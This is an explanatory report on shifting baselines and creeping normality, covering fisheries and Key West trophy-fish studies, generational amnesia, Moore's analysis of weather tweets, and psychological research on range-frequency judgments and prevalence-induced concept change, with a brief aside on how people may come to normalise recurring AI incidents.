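# Shifting baselines and the normalization of recurring harms

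## What shifting baselines are and where the idea comes from

A shifting baseline is a standard of comparison that moves with recent experience, so a lasting change comes to seem normal. The idea got its name in fisheries science in the 1990s, and most of the evidence for it still comes from people who fish or farm for a living. Researchers in other fields use it to explain why a harm that recurs, or worsens a little each year, can keep doing damage long after people stop remarking on it.

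When charter boats return to Key West, Florida, from the coral reefs, tourists pose at the dock beside a board hung with the biggest fish. A local professional photographed these boards from 1956 to 1985. For *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, Loren McClenachan took new pictures at the same docks in 2007 and measured the fish in both sets, using the boards for scale because their height had not changed. Across 1,275 fish, the average weight fell from 19.9 kilograms in the late 1950s to 2.3 kilograms in 2007. Large groupers had once made up two thirds of the weight on display, alongside sharks nearly two metres long. By 2007, almost three quarters of the trophies were snappers, with an average length of about 34 centimetres.

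Customers kept buying trips at about the same price as the fish got smaller. In 2007 dollars, a day's fishing cost between $40 and $48 throughout the half century, and from 1982 to 2006 neither the number of trips nor the number of passengers per trip changed significantly. A 1990s ban on harvesting two giant groupers explains some of the drop in size, but the decline remained when McClenachan left protected species out. The evidence about perception is weaker. Tourists also pay for the sun and the boat, so steady ticket sales don't show what size of fish they considered big.

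In this report, a *baseline* is the set of past conditions against which a person judges the present as normal or abnormal. A *shifting baseline* is one that moves with recent experience. *Creeping normality* is the acceptance of a large change because it happens in small steps. These terms can also describe how people respond to an *AI incident*, a reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

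### Pauly, Diamond and the frog

Daniel Pauly, a fisheries scientist, named the "shifting baseline syndrome" in a one-page essay in 1995. Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the size and species mix of fish stocks at the start of its careers as the natural state and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts from a smaller stock and does the same. Even if each generation calculates its losses correctly, the profession gradually comes to accept the disappearance of species and sets its targets too low.

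Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, found that the idea had been observed before it had a name, in a 1903 report by H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official. Fishers had reported whether the supply of Murray cod was the "same as before" or "falling off", and Dannevig remarked on how evenly opinion changed from the younger to the older fishers. Pauly's one-page paper became much more widely known. By March 2023 it had been cited 1,560 times, including in work on subjects as different as oil spills and disaster planning. Pauly later broadened the claim, writing in *The Solutions Journal* that every generation begins its conscious life by assessing the world and society around it, and judges later change against that starting point.

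A researcher's starting point can be as arbitrary as anyone else's. The reef at Key West had already changed by the 1950s, because commercial boats had fished its large groupers since at least the 1880s and thinned out its sharks in the 1930s and 1940s. In Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Going Down in History*, the oceanographer Jeremy Jackson complained that managers in the Keys took what they saw in the 1980s for pristine. Alleway and colleagues argue that whoever picks the starting date decides which losses count, and that colonial governments used the picture of a "pristine" wilderness to leave out the Indigenous people who had looked after the land. Researchers therefore need to justify their choice of baseline, even when it comes from an archive.

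The geographer Jared Diamond popularized "creeping normality" in *Collapse* (2005), which asks why societies fail to deal with problems that later look obvious. Diamond's account includes noise, which Pauly's lacks. Good and bad years alternate, so a slow decline is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation, and each year is only slightly worse on average than the one before. Diamond's best-known illustration is the felling of the last palm on Easter Island. In his telling, the forest had by then dwindled for so long that few people alive remembered big trees, and the last small one mattered to nobody. Archaeologists have disputed Diamond's history of the island, and some blame rats for much of the forest's loss, so the palm is better used as an illustration than as evidence.

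The popular image of shifting baselines is a frog that leaps out of hot water but stays in water that warms gradually until it boils. The story is biologically false. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs slowly in 1869. Those whose brains he had removed stayed put, but intact frogs grew agitated and tried to get out at about 25 °C. A few experimenters in the 1870s did report that frogs stayed motionless under extremely slow heating, but the zoologist Victor Hutchison, a specialist in amphibian heat tolerance, rejected the story, saying that a frog becomes more and more active as the water warms and leaves if it can. The image also fits shifting baselines poorly, because the frog fails to sense present conditions, whereas people with a shifted baseline may see the present accurately but lack knowledge of the past.

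### Two ways to lose the past

In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two ways people lose sight of an earlier state, and Jones (2021) sets out their definitions in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*. In *personal amnesia*, people who live through a change forget what came before, update their idea of normal, and come to believe that things were always roughly like this. In *generational amnesia*, older people remember some of the earlier state but do not pass it on, and newcomers take what they find as normal.

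Papworth's group also proposed a test that much of the literature had skipped. Researchers must first show, from evidence other than the memories under study, that the environment really changed. They must then show that people's perceptions fit one of two patterns. Under generational amnesia, people of all ages describe the present accurately, but older or more experienced people report more change. Under personal amnesia, people of all ages see no difference between past and present. The independent evidence is needed to rule out memory illusion, in which older people remember an abundance that never existed, because false and accurate memories can produce the same gap between old and young in a questionnaire.

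The most cited fisheries study passes only part of this test. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers of three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fishery resources had fallen by at least 60 percent in 50 years, according to Soga and Gaston's *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018). The old fishers named five times as many once-plentiful species that were now depleted as the young ones did, and four times as many exhausted fishing grounds. On their best day ever, they had landed up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the young had on theirs. A longer career gives more chances at a record day, though hardly enough to explain a gap of that size. Jones nevertheless declines to count the study as confirmation, because it infers experience from age, and the strict test requires comparing what people recall with a matching biological record.

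Newcomers who don't remember an earlier state may find a harmless explanation for the present one, and so see no reason to campaign for change. In the Brazilian fishing town of Arraial do Cabo, 73 percent of the older beach-seine fishers recognized one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*.

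Papworth's best evidence came from a village in Yorkshire, where the researchers compared residents' answers with two decades of bird counts. Older residents were better at naming the birds that had been most common 20 years earlier, the pattern expected from generational amnesia. Some residents thought that nothing had changed, and they tended to misremember today's common birds as the common birds of the past. In a 2021 review of the field, Jones found few other studies that compared memories with records. One of them covered 300 adults in 13 Bolivian villages, where older people recognized more of the recorded loss of forest and wildlife than younger hunters did.

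Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, looked for the same forgetting in historical records. Chinese official histories, local gazetteers and diaries describe floods and droughts in the Yellow River Basin from 1470 to 1900, and tree rings provide an independent estimate of how wet or dry each year was. If the chroniclers judged a dry year against the long run of history, the two series should agree best when the researchers scale the tree rings against the whole period. If the chroniclers judged it against their own lives, agreement should improve when the researchers scale each year's value against a few surrounding decades.

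The correlation improved modestly. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two series agree on the order of the years and runs from −1 to 1, rose from 0.19 to about 0.20 over the full period. Within 200-year stretches, the best window averaged 33 years, roughly a human generation, and raised the correlation by just under 20 percent. In a simulation, Song and colleagues reproduced a peak at the generational scale when simulated chroniclers judged by lived experience, but not when they judged by the shared archive. The archive existed, but whether people measured against it seems to have made the difference. The effect is small, though, and tree rings are themselves a rough measure of rainfall, with a correlation of only 0.35 with twentieth-century measurements. Picking the best of many windows also inflates the result.

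### Causes, consequences and the strength of the evidence

Soga and Gaston's 2018 review explains why people forget the earlier state so easily, starting with missing data. Most biodiversity monitoring in Europe began late in the twentieth century, after human pressure had reached more than half its current level, so even someone who looks for earlier records will find few. People, especially children, also spend less time outdoors than earlier generations did. Fewer of them can tell plants or birds apart, and people who can't identify a species are unlikely to notice when it is gone.

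The first consequence of shifting baselines is that people tolerate more damage, because they judge it against what they are used to. Their ideas of what is worth protecting also change. In north-central Arizona, a century without fire had left the pine forests unusually dense, and the rural residents living nearest to them were less willing than others to support thinning. The researchers inferred that a thinned forest no longer looked healthy to these residents. Managers may then write the degraded state into policy. On the Dogger Bank, a North Sea fishing ground exploited since before the sixteenth century, planners based conservation targets on present-day data alone. Soga and Gaston describe this as a loop in which tolerance permits further decline, which the next generation then sees as normal.

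*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024), a later paper by the same two ecologists, examines how often the pattern occurs. It covers 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages or levels of experience perceive environmental change.

| Subject | Measures | Older people hold the higher baseline | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people hold the higher baseline |
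|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources, chiefly fish | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

Excluding unclear results, older people held the higher baseline in 55 of 64 cases, or 86 percent. This figure counts only the direction of each difference, so a study in which old and young barely differed weighs as much as one in which they differed enormously, and the underlying studies range that widely. Their average quality score was 2 out of 5. Soga and Gaston themselves suggest that the near-perfect result for fisheries may be partly due to authors and journals not publishing null results. All the studies surveyed people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people, so they cannot distinguish a standard that falls over the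 years from a lasting difference between cohorts. Most also lacked the historical records needed to rule out false nostalgia. Research on climate perception has a related weakness. Rusere, Stanley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 204 articles that compare perceptions with weather records and concluded that inconsistent methods have left it unclear how well the two agree.

The evidence is thinnest for the group Pauly had in mind. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (2021), Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. They asked about the current, maximum and target numbers of six species and found that experience had no significant effect on any of the three answers. They calculated that any effect a larger sample might have revealed would be too small to matter in practice.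 England's unusually good bird records may explain the result. If missing data causes the syndrome, people who work with long series of counts should be the least affected.

So the age gap is common, but only a handful of studies support the strict version of the claim by checking memories against records. Baselines can also rise when conditions improve, and people can misjudge a recovery as readily as a loss. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* makes this point in discussing the public's ability to hold governments to their promises.

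### Four things that can fade

People can stop noticing a recurring harm without ceasing to care about it, though writers on the subject often infer one from the other. Four separate responses are involved. Surprise is the sense that an event departs from the baseline. Talk is how much people comment on the event, which researchers measured by counting Twitter posts about unusual temperatures. Moral condemnation is the judgment that somebody did wrong, and demand for action is the wish that somebody would do something about it.

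People can stop being surprised by a harm without excusing it or losing the will to act against it. Residents of a street with frequent burglaries are not surprised by the next one and may hardly mention it, yet they still think burglary is wrong and may vote for whoever promises more police. In the Arizona forests, by contrast, no one had excused a wrongdoer, but support for action was weak because people had come to see the dense forest as healthy. Demand for action can also fade for reasons that have little to do with memory. Jones describes a study in which people believed that certain species were recovering after new conservation laws had passed, without biological evidence that they were. There is some direct evidence that shifted baselines affect demand for action. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*,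 surveyed the British public about ten bird species and found signs that shifted baselines lower the priority people give to birds in decline. That is one survey of one kind of harm, and for other harms, a drop in surprise or discussion is not enough to show that demand for action has fallen.

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence, where small failures have become routine. Chatbots invent court cases that lawyers then cite, and driverless taxis stop in the middle of junctions. As such incidents accumulate, people may find each one less remarkable, or they may see a pattern and grow more alarmed. Both could also happen at once, with people talking less about each incident but supporting regulation more.

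Papworth's test also applies to AI failures, but it is hard to meet. It requires a record of failures that doesn't depend on how newsworthy they seemed, and a decision about what to count, since the number of failures can rise while the rate per use falls. If a fault has become rarer, people who worry less about it have learned from the change rather than grown complacent. The timescale also differs, because chatbots reached the general public only in late 2022. Most adults who use them have lived through the whole record, so any forgetting among them must so far be mostly personal rather than generational. Generational turnover happens sooner in companies and schools. A new engineer may learn to see a known fault as an ordinary feature of the system, which is one ingredient of what sociologists call the normalization of deviance, and the youngest pupils have never known a classroom without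 these systems.

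## How quickly people's idea of normal weather changes

Interviews with old and young fishers can reveal a gap between generations, but not how fast one person's baseline moves. Weather is better for studying this because temperature readings provide the independent record that Papworth's test requires, and people comment on the weather without being asked. The best-known estimate, based on Twitter posts in the United States, suggests that people stop remarking on an unusual temperature after about five years of repetition, although it continues to worsen their moods.

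### Counting tweets about the weather

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) compared how often people tweeted about the weather with the temperatures their counties had experienced in earlier years. The data were 2.18 billion tweets geolocated to the continental United States, posted by 12.8 million users between March 2014 and November 2016. A program labelled a tweet as about the weather if it contained any word from a fixed list, and the researchers counted these tweets for each county and week. They treated the count as a measure of *remarkability*, meaning how much comment an event draws.

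Moore's group averaged daily maximum temperatures by week. An *anomaly* is the difference between a present value and a baseline. In this step, the baseline was fixed at the county's average for the same week of the year from 1981 to 1990, the earliest decade in the temperature dataset. Some places and seasons have warmed considerably since then, while others have barely changed or have cooled. A week three degrees colder than the baseline might therefore come for the fifth year in a row in one county and the first in another. The study relies on such differences. Its tweets span less than three years, so it did not track the same people losing interest over five years.

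The main regression predicts the logarithm of the number of weather tweets in each county each week from the reference temperature and more recent temperatures. It controls for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users. It also includes fixed effects, separate terms that absorb whatever a group of observations has in common. County fixed effects remove lasting differences between counties, such as a population that always talks more about the weather. Other fixed effects remove each state's monthly seasonal pattern and any trend that affected the whole country in a given year.

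People commented more on the same weather when it was unusual for the place and season than when it was typical. At around 22 °C, they commented equally on unusually warm and unusually cold weeks. In cold weather, they commented most on weeks that were colder than usual, and in hot weather on weeks that were hotter than usual. People also commented more on cold and less on warmth in counties that had been warmer over the previous five years than in the 1980s. The pattern was reversed in counties that had cooled.

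To measure how quickly people adjust, the researchers estimated how much a county's anomalies in each of the previous 15 years raise or lower comment today. They did this separately for the coldest quarter of the data, below 13.6 °C, and for weeks with humidity over 80 percent in the hottest quarter, above 28.3 °C. In the cold group, a week three degrees below the reference draws extra comment the first time. Similar cold two to eight years earlier reduces comment, and the extra comment disappears in a county with more than five such years in a row. In Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*, Frances Moore, an environmental scientist at the University of California, Davis, said that the decline begins after two years and is complete after eight. Comment on humid heat seems to fade even faster, though the smaller sample makes that estimate less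 precise.

### Less surprised, but no happier

People may have commented less because they had bought better coats or air conditioners and the temperature no longer bothered them. Or it may have bothered them as much as ever, and they had merely come to expect it. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by measuring the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, using two programs that score words as positive or negative. Earlier research had found that both very hot and very cold days make people's posts more negative.

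Temperatures three degrees off the reference still went with gloomier tweets after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on them. If people had adapted, this dip in mood should have shrunk with repetition, as comment did. Leaving out tweets about the weather mattered because a measure based on complaints about it would have improved as soon as people stopped complaining. The researchers concluded that expectations had changed, but that adaptation had done little to make the temperatures less unpleasant.

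Heat and cold affect more than mood, however. An air conditioner may prevent heatstroke without making someone less irritable on the way to work. Some kinds of protection do improve mood. *A 43-Million-Person Investigation into Weather and Expressed Sentiment in a Changing Climate* (Wang, Obradovich and Zheng, 2020) found that central heating made people in China more resilient to cold, while air conditioning brought no substantial benefit in summer. *Unequal impacts of rising temperatures on global human sentiment* (Wang, Guetta-Jeanrenaud and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 1.2 billion posts from 157 countries. Days above 35 °C lowered sentiment by 25 percent in low- and middle-income countries and by 8 percent in rich ones. Wealth therefore seems to help people adapt somewhat, presumably through buildings and working conditions that take longer to change than the 15 years in Moore's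 model.

A British survey casts some doubt on the mood effect itself. *Come Rain or Shine* (Sansone, 2026) found mostly insignificant changes in reported happiness, sleep and emotional state among people interviewed in the 30 days after an extreme local temperature. Those interviews could have taken place weeks after the weather had passed, whereas Moore's group measured mood during the same week, so both results can be right.

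### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

Moore and colleagues turned their estimates into a formula for the temperature that people expect. In year *y*, the baseline *B* for a given county and week is a weighted sum of the temperatures *T* in the same week two to eight years earlier:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

The weight on each year is that year's share of the total fading effect. If βₖ is the estimated effect of an anomaly *k* years ago on comment today, then wₖ = βₖ / (β₂ + β₃ + … + β₈). The years from two to four back get the most weight. Last year's weather is left out because the estimated reversal begins only in the second year.

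Suppose the temperature rises by the same amount, *g*, every year. The temperature *k* years ago was then lower than today's by *g* times *k*. Put that into the formula and the baseline comes out as today's temperature minus *gL*, where *L* is the average lag, 2w₂ + 3w₃ + … + 8w₈. The anomaly that people perceive is the difference between today's temperature and the baseline:

T(y) − B(y) = gL

If all seven years have equal weight, the average lag is exactly five years. With warming of 0.05 °C a year, the perceived anomaly grows for the first eight years and then stays at 0.25 °C, however long the warming continues.

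| Years since warming began | Actual warming (°C) | Rise in baseline (°C) | Perceived anomaly (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 88, if warming stops at year 80 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The heavier weights on recent years that Moore's group estimated would shorten the average lag and make the perceived anomaly even smaller. A person with this kind of baseline notices how fast the climate is warming but not how much it has warmed in total. If the warming slowed from 0.05 to 0.02 °C a year, the perceived anomaly would drop from 0.25 to 0.10 °C within eight years, and the climate would seem to be returning to normal while it was still getting hotter. A longer memory would make the anomaly larger but wouldn't remove the problem. Someone who compared each year with the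 average of the previous 30 would perceive a steady anomaly of 0.78 °C as long as warming continued at 0.05 °C a year.

Other quantities grow by a percentage, as a count of AI incidents might. If such a count rises by a fraction *r* each year, its value *k* years ago was today's value divided by (1+r)ᵏ. Today's value then cancels out of the ratio of present to baseline:

X(y) / B(y) = 1 / [w₂/(1+r)² + w₃/(1+r)³ + … + w₈/(1+r)⁸]

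If a count grows 20 percent a year and the years in the baseline are weighted equally, the present is always about 2.3 times the baseline. After 20 years the count is 38 times its original level, but it still looks 2.3 times as high as normal. If growth then stops, the ratio falls to 1.25 after four years and to 1 after eight, even though the count is still 38 times its original level. The absolute gap between present and baseline widens as long as growth continues, so the conclusion holds only for people who judge by proportion. Moore's group fitted the weights to temperatures, and nobody has shown that the same span of years applies to anything else.

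Temperatures vary from year to year, which makes a small constant anomaly even harder to notice. Moore and colleagues applied their formula to 40 simulations of the American climate up to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. The warming was very large relative to the fixed average for 1981 to 2010, but anomalies relative to the moving baseline stayed only slightly above zero. In 26 percent of years they were below zero, meaning that the year would have felt cooler than expected. If the perceived anomalies follow a bell curve, their average is only about two thirds of a standard deviation above zero.

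The projection assumes that people in 2090 will adjust as Twitter users did in 2016. Moore's group acknowledged that high emissions would bring temperatures outside the range of their data, and that people may then reach physical limits they would notice no matter what weather they were used to.

### Weak points in the five-year estimate

The finding is most precise for cold weather, although the worry is about heat. The weights in the formula come entirely from the cold sample. Moore's group considered this the cautious choice because comments about heat appeared to decline sooner. But when the researchers added dry heat to the humid heat in their analysis, the initial effect on comments shrank and the estimates for earlier years became very uncertain. They suggested either that humidity is what makes heat hard to bear, or that restricting the sample to humid weeks had removed hot states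 such as Texas and Arizona, where most people have air conditioning.

In Route Fifty's *Why Americans Might Never Notice Climate Change's Hotter Weather* (2019), the sociologist Aaron McCright objected that Twitter users are a minority of Americans and probably an unrepresentative one. He said that software that sorts tweets by keyword misses sarcasm and makes basic mistakes. People checked a sample of 6,000 tweets, but two billion are too many to check by hand. McCright also objected that the study ignores how long each person had lived in the area.

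The last of these objections could directly affect the five-year figure. Someone who moved to Minnesota three years ago has no memory of the cold there eight years ago. If enough people move, a county's older weather will have little influence on what its residents say, even if they all have excellent memories. The estimate would then partly measure how often Americans move. Moore's data describe the history of places, so they can't separate the effect of moving from that of forgetting.

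News coverage is another possible cause of the decline. If editors lose interest in a third mild winter in a row, their readers may stop tweeting about it for that reason alone. Moore and colleagues estimated from a sample that media organizations wrote less than 5 percent of the tweets, too few to produce the whole decline. They conceded that the influence would be larger if coverage prompts individuals to comment.

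Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak (2026), in *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern*, measured a similar influence in Europe. They combined 1.2 million news articles with surveys in 200 regions from 2014 to 2019, and counted people as concerned if they named climate change among the two most important issues facing the European Union. Unusual warmth raised both climate coverage and concern. National news accounted for about 12 to 15 percent of the effect on concern, and regional news had no significant effect. The margin of error is wide, and a fairly weak unmeasured influence on both coverage and concern could cancel the result. Still, the news the researchers measured did not account for most of the effect, which makes it less likely that editors alone explain the American tweets.

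### Floods, storms and fires

Moore's group limited its claim to ordinary temperatures. The researchers thought people might be slower to accept storms, droughts, wildfires and floods as normal, because these do more damage and are harder to overlook. A follow-up study, *Using remarkability to define coastal flooding thresholds* (Moore and Obradovich, 2020), partly answers whether this is true of floods. Moore and Obradovich collected 473,000 tweets about flooding from 237 counties on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, mainly to find the tide height at which residents start to notice a flood.

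In most counties, people began to notice flooding when the tide reached the official level for a minor flood. In 22 counties, including those containing Miami and Boston, they noticed it at lower tides. The largest gap was near Beaumont, Texas, where the tide gauge never reached the official flood level during the study. Residents there still tweeted about at least ten serious floods that closed schools or kept people from getting to work, nearly all during rain. In Wilmington, North Carolina, the official level was too low. The gauge recorded a minor flood every four or five days, but the water covered only one undeveloped, low-lying road, and residents noticed about half of these events.

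In the same data, a minor flood drew more tweets when the previous one was long ago than when it was recent. WLRN (2020), a public radio station in Miami, reported this as a possible sign that Miamians are getting used to flooding, but the pattern comes from the whole coast, not Miami in particular. Moore and Obradovich warned that they could not tell whether residents had stopped being surprised or had adapted, for instance by learning which streets to avoid. They also read all 3,305 tweets from three counties that their keyword list had identified as being about floods, and found that 64 percent were about something else. These errors did not vary with the tide, so they probably did not create the pattern.

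If people get used to floods, tweets are a poor way to locate them. The places that flood most often would produce the fewest tweets per flood, so a planner relying on tweets would set the threshold for danger too high there.

### Does experience of the weather change beliefs?

Moore and colleagues suggested that the decline in comments about the weather could matter for politics, because governments tend to act on a problem while the public is paying attention to it. Comparing counties, they found that the share of residents who believe in climate change was related to recent temperatures measured against the moving baseline, even after controlling for warming since the 1980s and differences between states. They described this result as preliminary, and it does not cover support for any policy.

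According to Grist's *Your weather tweets are showing your climate amnesia*, the proportion of Americans worried about climate change rose by 16 percentage points in the five years after 2013, to nearly 70 percent, whereas a simple reading of the tweets would predict a fall. The geographer Peter Howe accepted that the fading of comment was real, but he had found in surveys that people in 89 countries could tell when average temperatures were rising. Moore replied that personal experience of the weather is not people's main source of information about the climate and won't persuade them on its own.

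Stone (2025), in *2024 was the hottest year ever*, quotes a similar judgment from Ed Maibach, who directs a centre for climate communication at George Mason University and edited Moore's paper for the journal. Maibach's surveys find that people notice changes in their local weather if they have lived there long enough. This is compatible with the tweets, because someone who no longer bothers to mention a warm February may still answer correctly when an interviewer asks whether winters used to be colder. A fall in unprompted comments therefore doesn't prove that people have what Papworth called personal amnesia.

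The effect of a single hot spell on opinion seems to be short. Sansone used a British survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, on dates unrelated to the weather, to compare each person's answers shortly after a heatwave with their answers at other times. Only the most extreme heat raised an index of climate concern, by about 3 percent, and the effect faded within two to three months. The effect was stronger when the heat lasted at least three days. In an earlier American study by the economist Tatyana Deryugina, the Illinois News Bureau reported, heatwaves made no difference to beliefs in surveys 8 to 11 months later, although longer spells of unusual temperature from the same period did.

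Sansone also followed people over roughly six years, from 2012–14 to 2018–20. Concern about the climate grew in general, but it rose about 2 points less on a 100-point scale among people who had lived through the most hot spells than among comparable people who had lived through none. This loosely fits the idea that repetition dulls the response. However, the gap appears only after statistical adjustment; the raw average increases were 5.4 points with no hot spells and 5.3 with the most. The gap was largest among homeowners and people who were already worried. Sansone suspects that those with the most to lose persuade themselves not to worry, which would be a different process from a shifting baseline. Political upheavals such as Brexit may also have affected hotter areas differently.

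Comparing today's temperature with a fixed past can draw people's attention when heat alone does not. Hyde and Albarracín (2023), in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, surveyed 1,605 American adults and counted the days in 2022 when each person's county was hotter than on the same date in any earlier year on record. People can't feel whether a day breaks a record, since that depends on past temperatures for that date. Three days at 100 °F in Philadelphia would break no records in the first week of July but three in the last week, because of when past heatwaves occurred. Yet people in counties with more record days were more likely to think that excessive heat across the country was worse than in previous years, while their county's overall warmth that year made no significant difference.

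The effect was small. Each record day moved answers by 0.008 points on a five-point scale. The average respondent had experienced about seven, for a total of 0.06 points. The effect did not extend to belief in climate change. Hyde and Albarracín assume that people heard about the records from the news or from one another, but they did not measure this.

Even severe weather doesn't reliably lead people to support action. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of the share of each population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather. For five of the seven, including floods, droughts and heatwaves, exposure did not predict support for climate policies. Support was higher in countries with more wildfires and lower in those with more heavy rain,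 but both links disappeared after accounting for land area and national belief in climate change. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were consistently more supportive across countries. The researchers knew only each respondent's country, so they could not test whether people whose own homes had flooded or burned felt differently from others in the same country.

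## Why an event seems milder once worse ones are common

In the formula that Moore's group fitted to tweets, the temperature people expect is an average of recent years. Psychologists have found similar comparisons in judgments of weight, pay, pain and wrongdoing. People rate a thing by where it stands among the others they have encountered, so a middling event seems mild if most of the others were worse. Laboratory experiments support this well for simple judgments, but the results for moral judgments conflict, and researchers have barely tested what happens when a harm becomes more common.

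### Average, range and rank

The psychologist Harry Helson proposed in *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964) that people judge each stimulus against a neutral point, the *adaptation level*, which is roughly a weighted average of what they have experienced before. A weight feels heavy if it is above that point and light if it is below. By the same logic, a run of severe incidents raises the adaptation level, so an incident that would once have seemed severe may now seem mild.

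Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, replaced the single average with two comparisons. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes every rating as a compromise between a stimulus's position in the range and its rank. For the severity of a harm, this *range-frequency rule* reads:

judged severity = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (share of remembered events that were milder)

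An event's position in the range is 0 if it is as mild as the mildest one remembered and 1 if it is as bad as the worst. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much this position counts relative to the event's rank.

If range and rank each have a weight of 0.5, an incident's judged severity is the average of its two scores. For a person who remembers incidents of severity 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9, a new incident of severity 5 is halfway between the extremes, so its range score is 0.5. Four of the five remembered incidents were milder, so its rank score is 0.8 and its judged severity is 0.65. If the remembered incidents were 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the range score would still be 0.5, but only one of the five would be milder, so the rank score would fall to 0.2 and the judged severity to 0.35.

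Helson's theory also predicts a fall in this example, because the average of the remembered incidents rises from 3.4 to 6.2. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter has to change the ranks without changing the average. Memories of 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 and of 1, 2, 2, 6, 6, 9 have the same average and the same extremes, but Parducci's rule gives an incident of severity 5 a score of 0.67 with the first set and 0.50 with the second. Many experiments have found that rank has this kind of effect. Some studies of satisfaction published in 2021 did not, though *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* argues that they were not designed to be powerful tests.

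In one of Parducci's experiments, participants turned over cards to win money and rated how satisfying each payoff was. The first group won between 1 and 21 cents, usually near the top of that range. The second won between 7 and 27 cents, usually near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents. As the rule predicts, a middling payoff satisfied people less when large payoffs were common. But the first group was more satisfied on average, at 4.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.4 for the second, because more of its payoffs were near the top of their range.

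*Pain ratings reflect cognitive context* (2013) found that people gave the same pressure a higher pain rating when it ranked highest among the pressures they had felt. *Sentencing, severity, and social norms* extends the idea to crime. Its participants believed, on average, that 84 percent of people illegally downloaded more software than they did. How serious they considered their own downloading depended on how they thought it compared with other people's, not on the amount.

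### Do worse wrongs excuse lesser ones?

Parducci reported in 1968 that people judged a misdeed more severely if they had first read about minor ones. Research from this period often used very small offences, such as keeping a dime found in a telephone booth or cheating at solitaire (Birnbaum, 1972).

Experiments with more serious wrongs have produced a different result. Geiser (2022) asked people to evaluate sexual misconduct by the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein, with Weinstein's as the greater wrong. Across four experiments with this and other pairs of offences, people condemned the two wrongs more similarly when they judged the greater one first. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports the same asymmetry in seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. People readily condemned a worse act more strongly after a lesser one, but in the reverse order they often condemned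 both equally. Under Parducci's rule, the lesser act should have seemed milder after the worse one. People may hesitate to call an act less bad because doing so sounds like excusing it. However, these experiments compared a few acts directly, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of exposure to severe ones.

People may rate an event as less bad after hearing of worse ones because they are using the scale differently, not because their opinion of the event has changed. For example, someone who has just read about murders may save the 7 on a seven-point scale for murder. Across nine experiments in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026), participants seemed to rate a humiliating prank as just as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or more so. This result disappeared when they judged the acts against an explicit moral benchmark.

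### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical research

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports studies of yes-or-no decisions instead of ratings. Harvard students decided whether dots were blue, whether faces were threatening and whether researchers should be allowed to run certain experiments. The paper uses the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for the widening of a category when its instances become rare. The category narrows when they become common.

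In the first study, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, ranging from very purple to very blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum. After the first 200 dots, that share fell in steps to 6 percent for some students and stayed at half for the others. By the end, the students who saw few blue dots called some intermediate dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other group's judgments did not change.

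| Study | Students analysed | Material | What the researchers changed | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Dots | Blue dots became rare | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | Dots | The same, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | Dots | The same, with instructions to be consistent and a prize for some | Widened |
| 4 | 37 | Dots | Blue dots became rare suddenly or gradually | Widened |
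| 5 | 22 | Dots | Blue dots became common | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Faces | Threatening faces became rare | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Research proposals | Unethical proposals became rare | Widened |

Knowing about the change did not prevent it. In the third study, the researchers told some students to give the same answer if they saw a colour again. They gave others the same instruction and offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent participants. The instruction alone did not help, and adding the bonus weakened the effect but did not remove it. A small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, though, so people with more at stake might do better.

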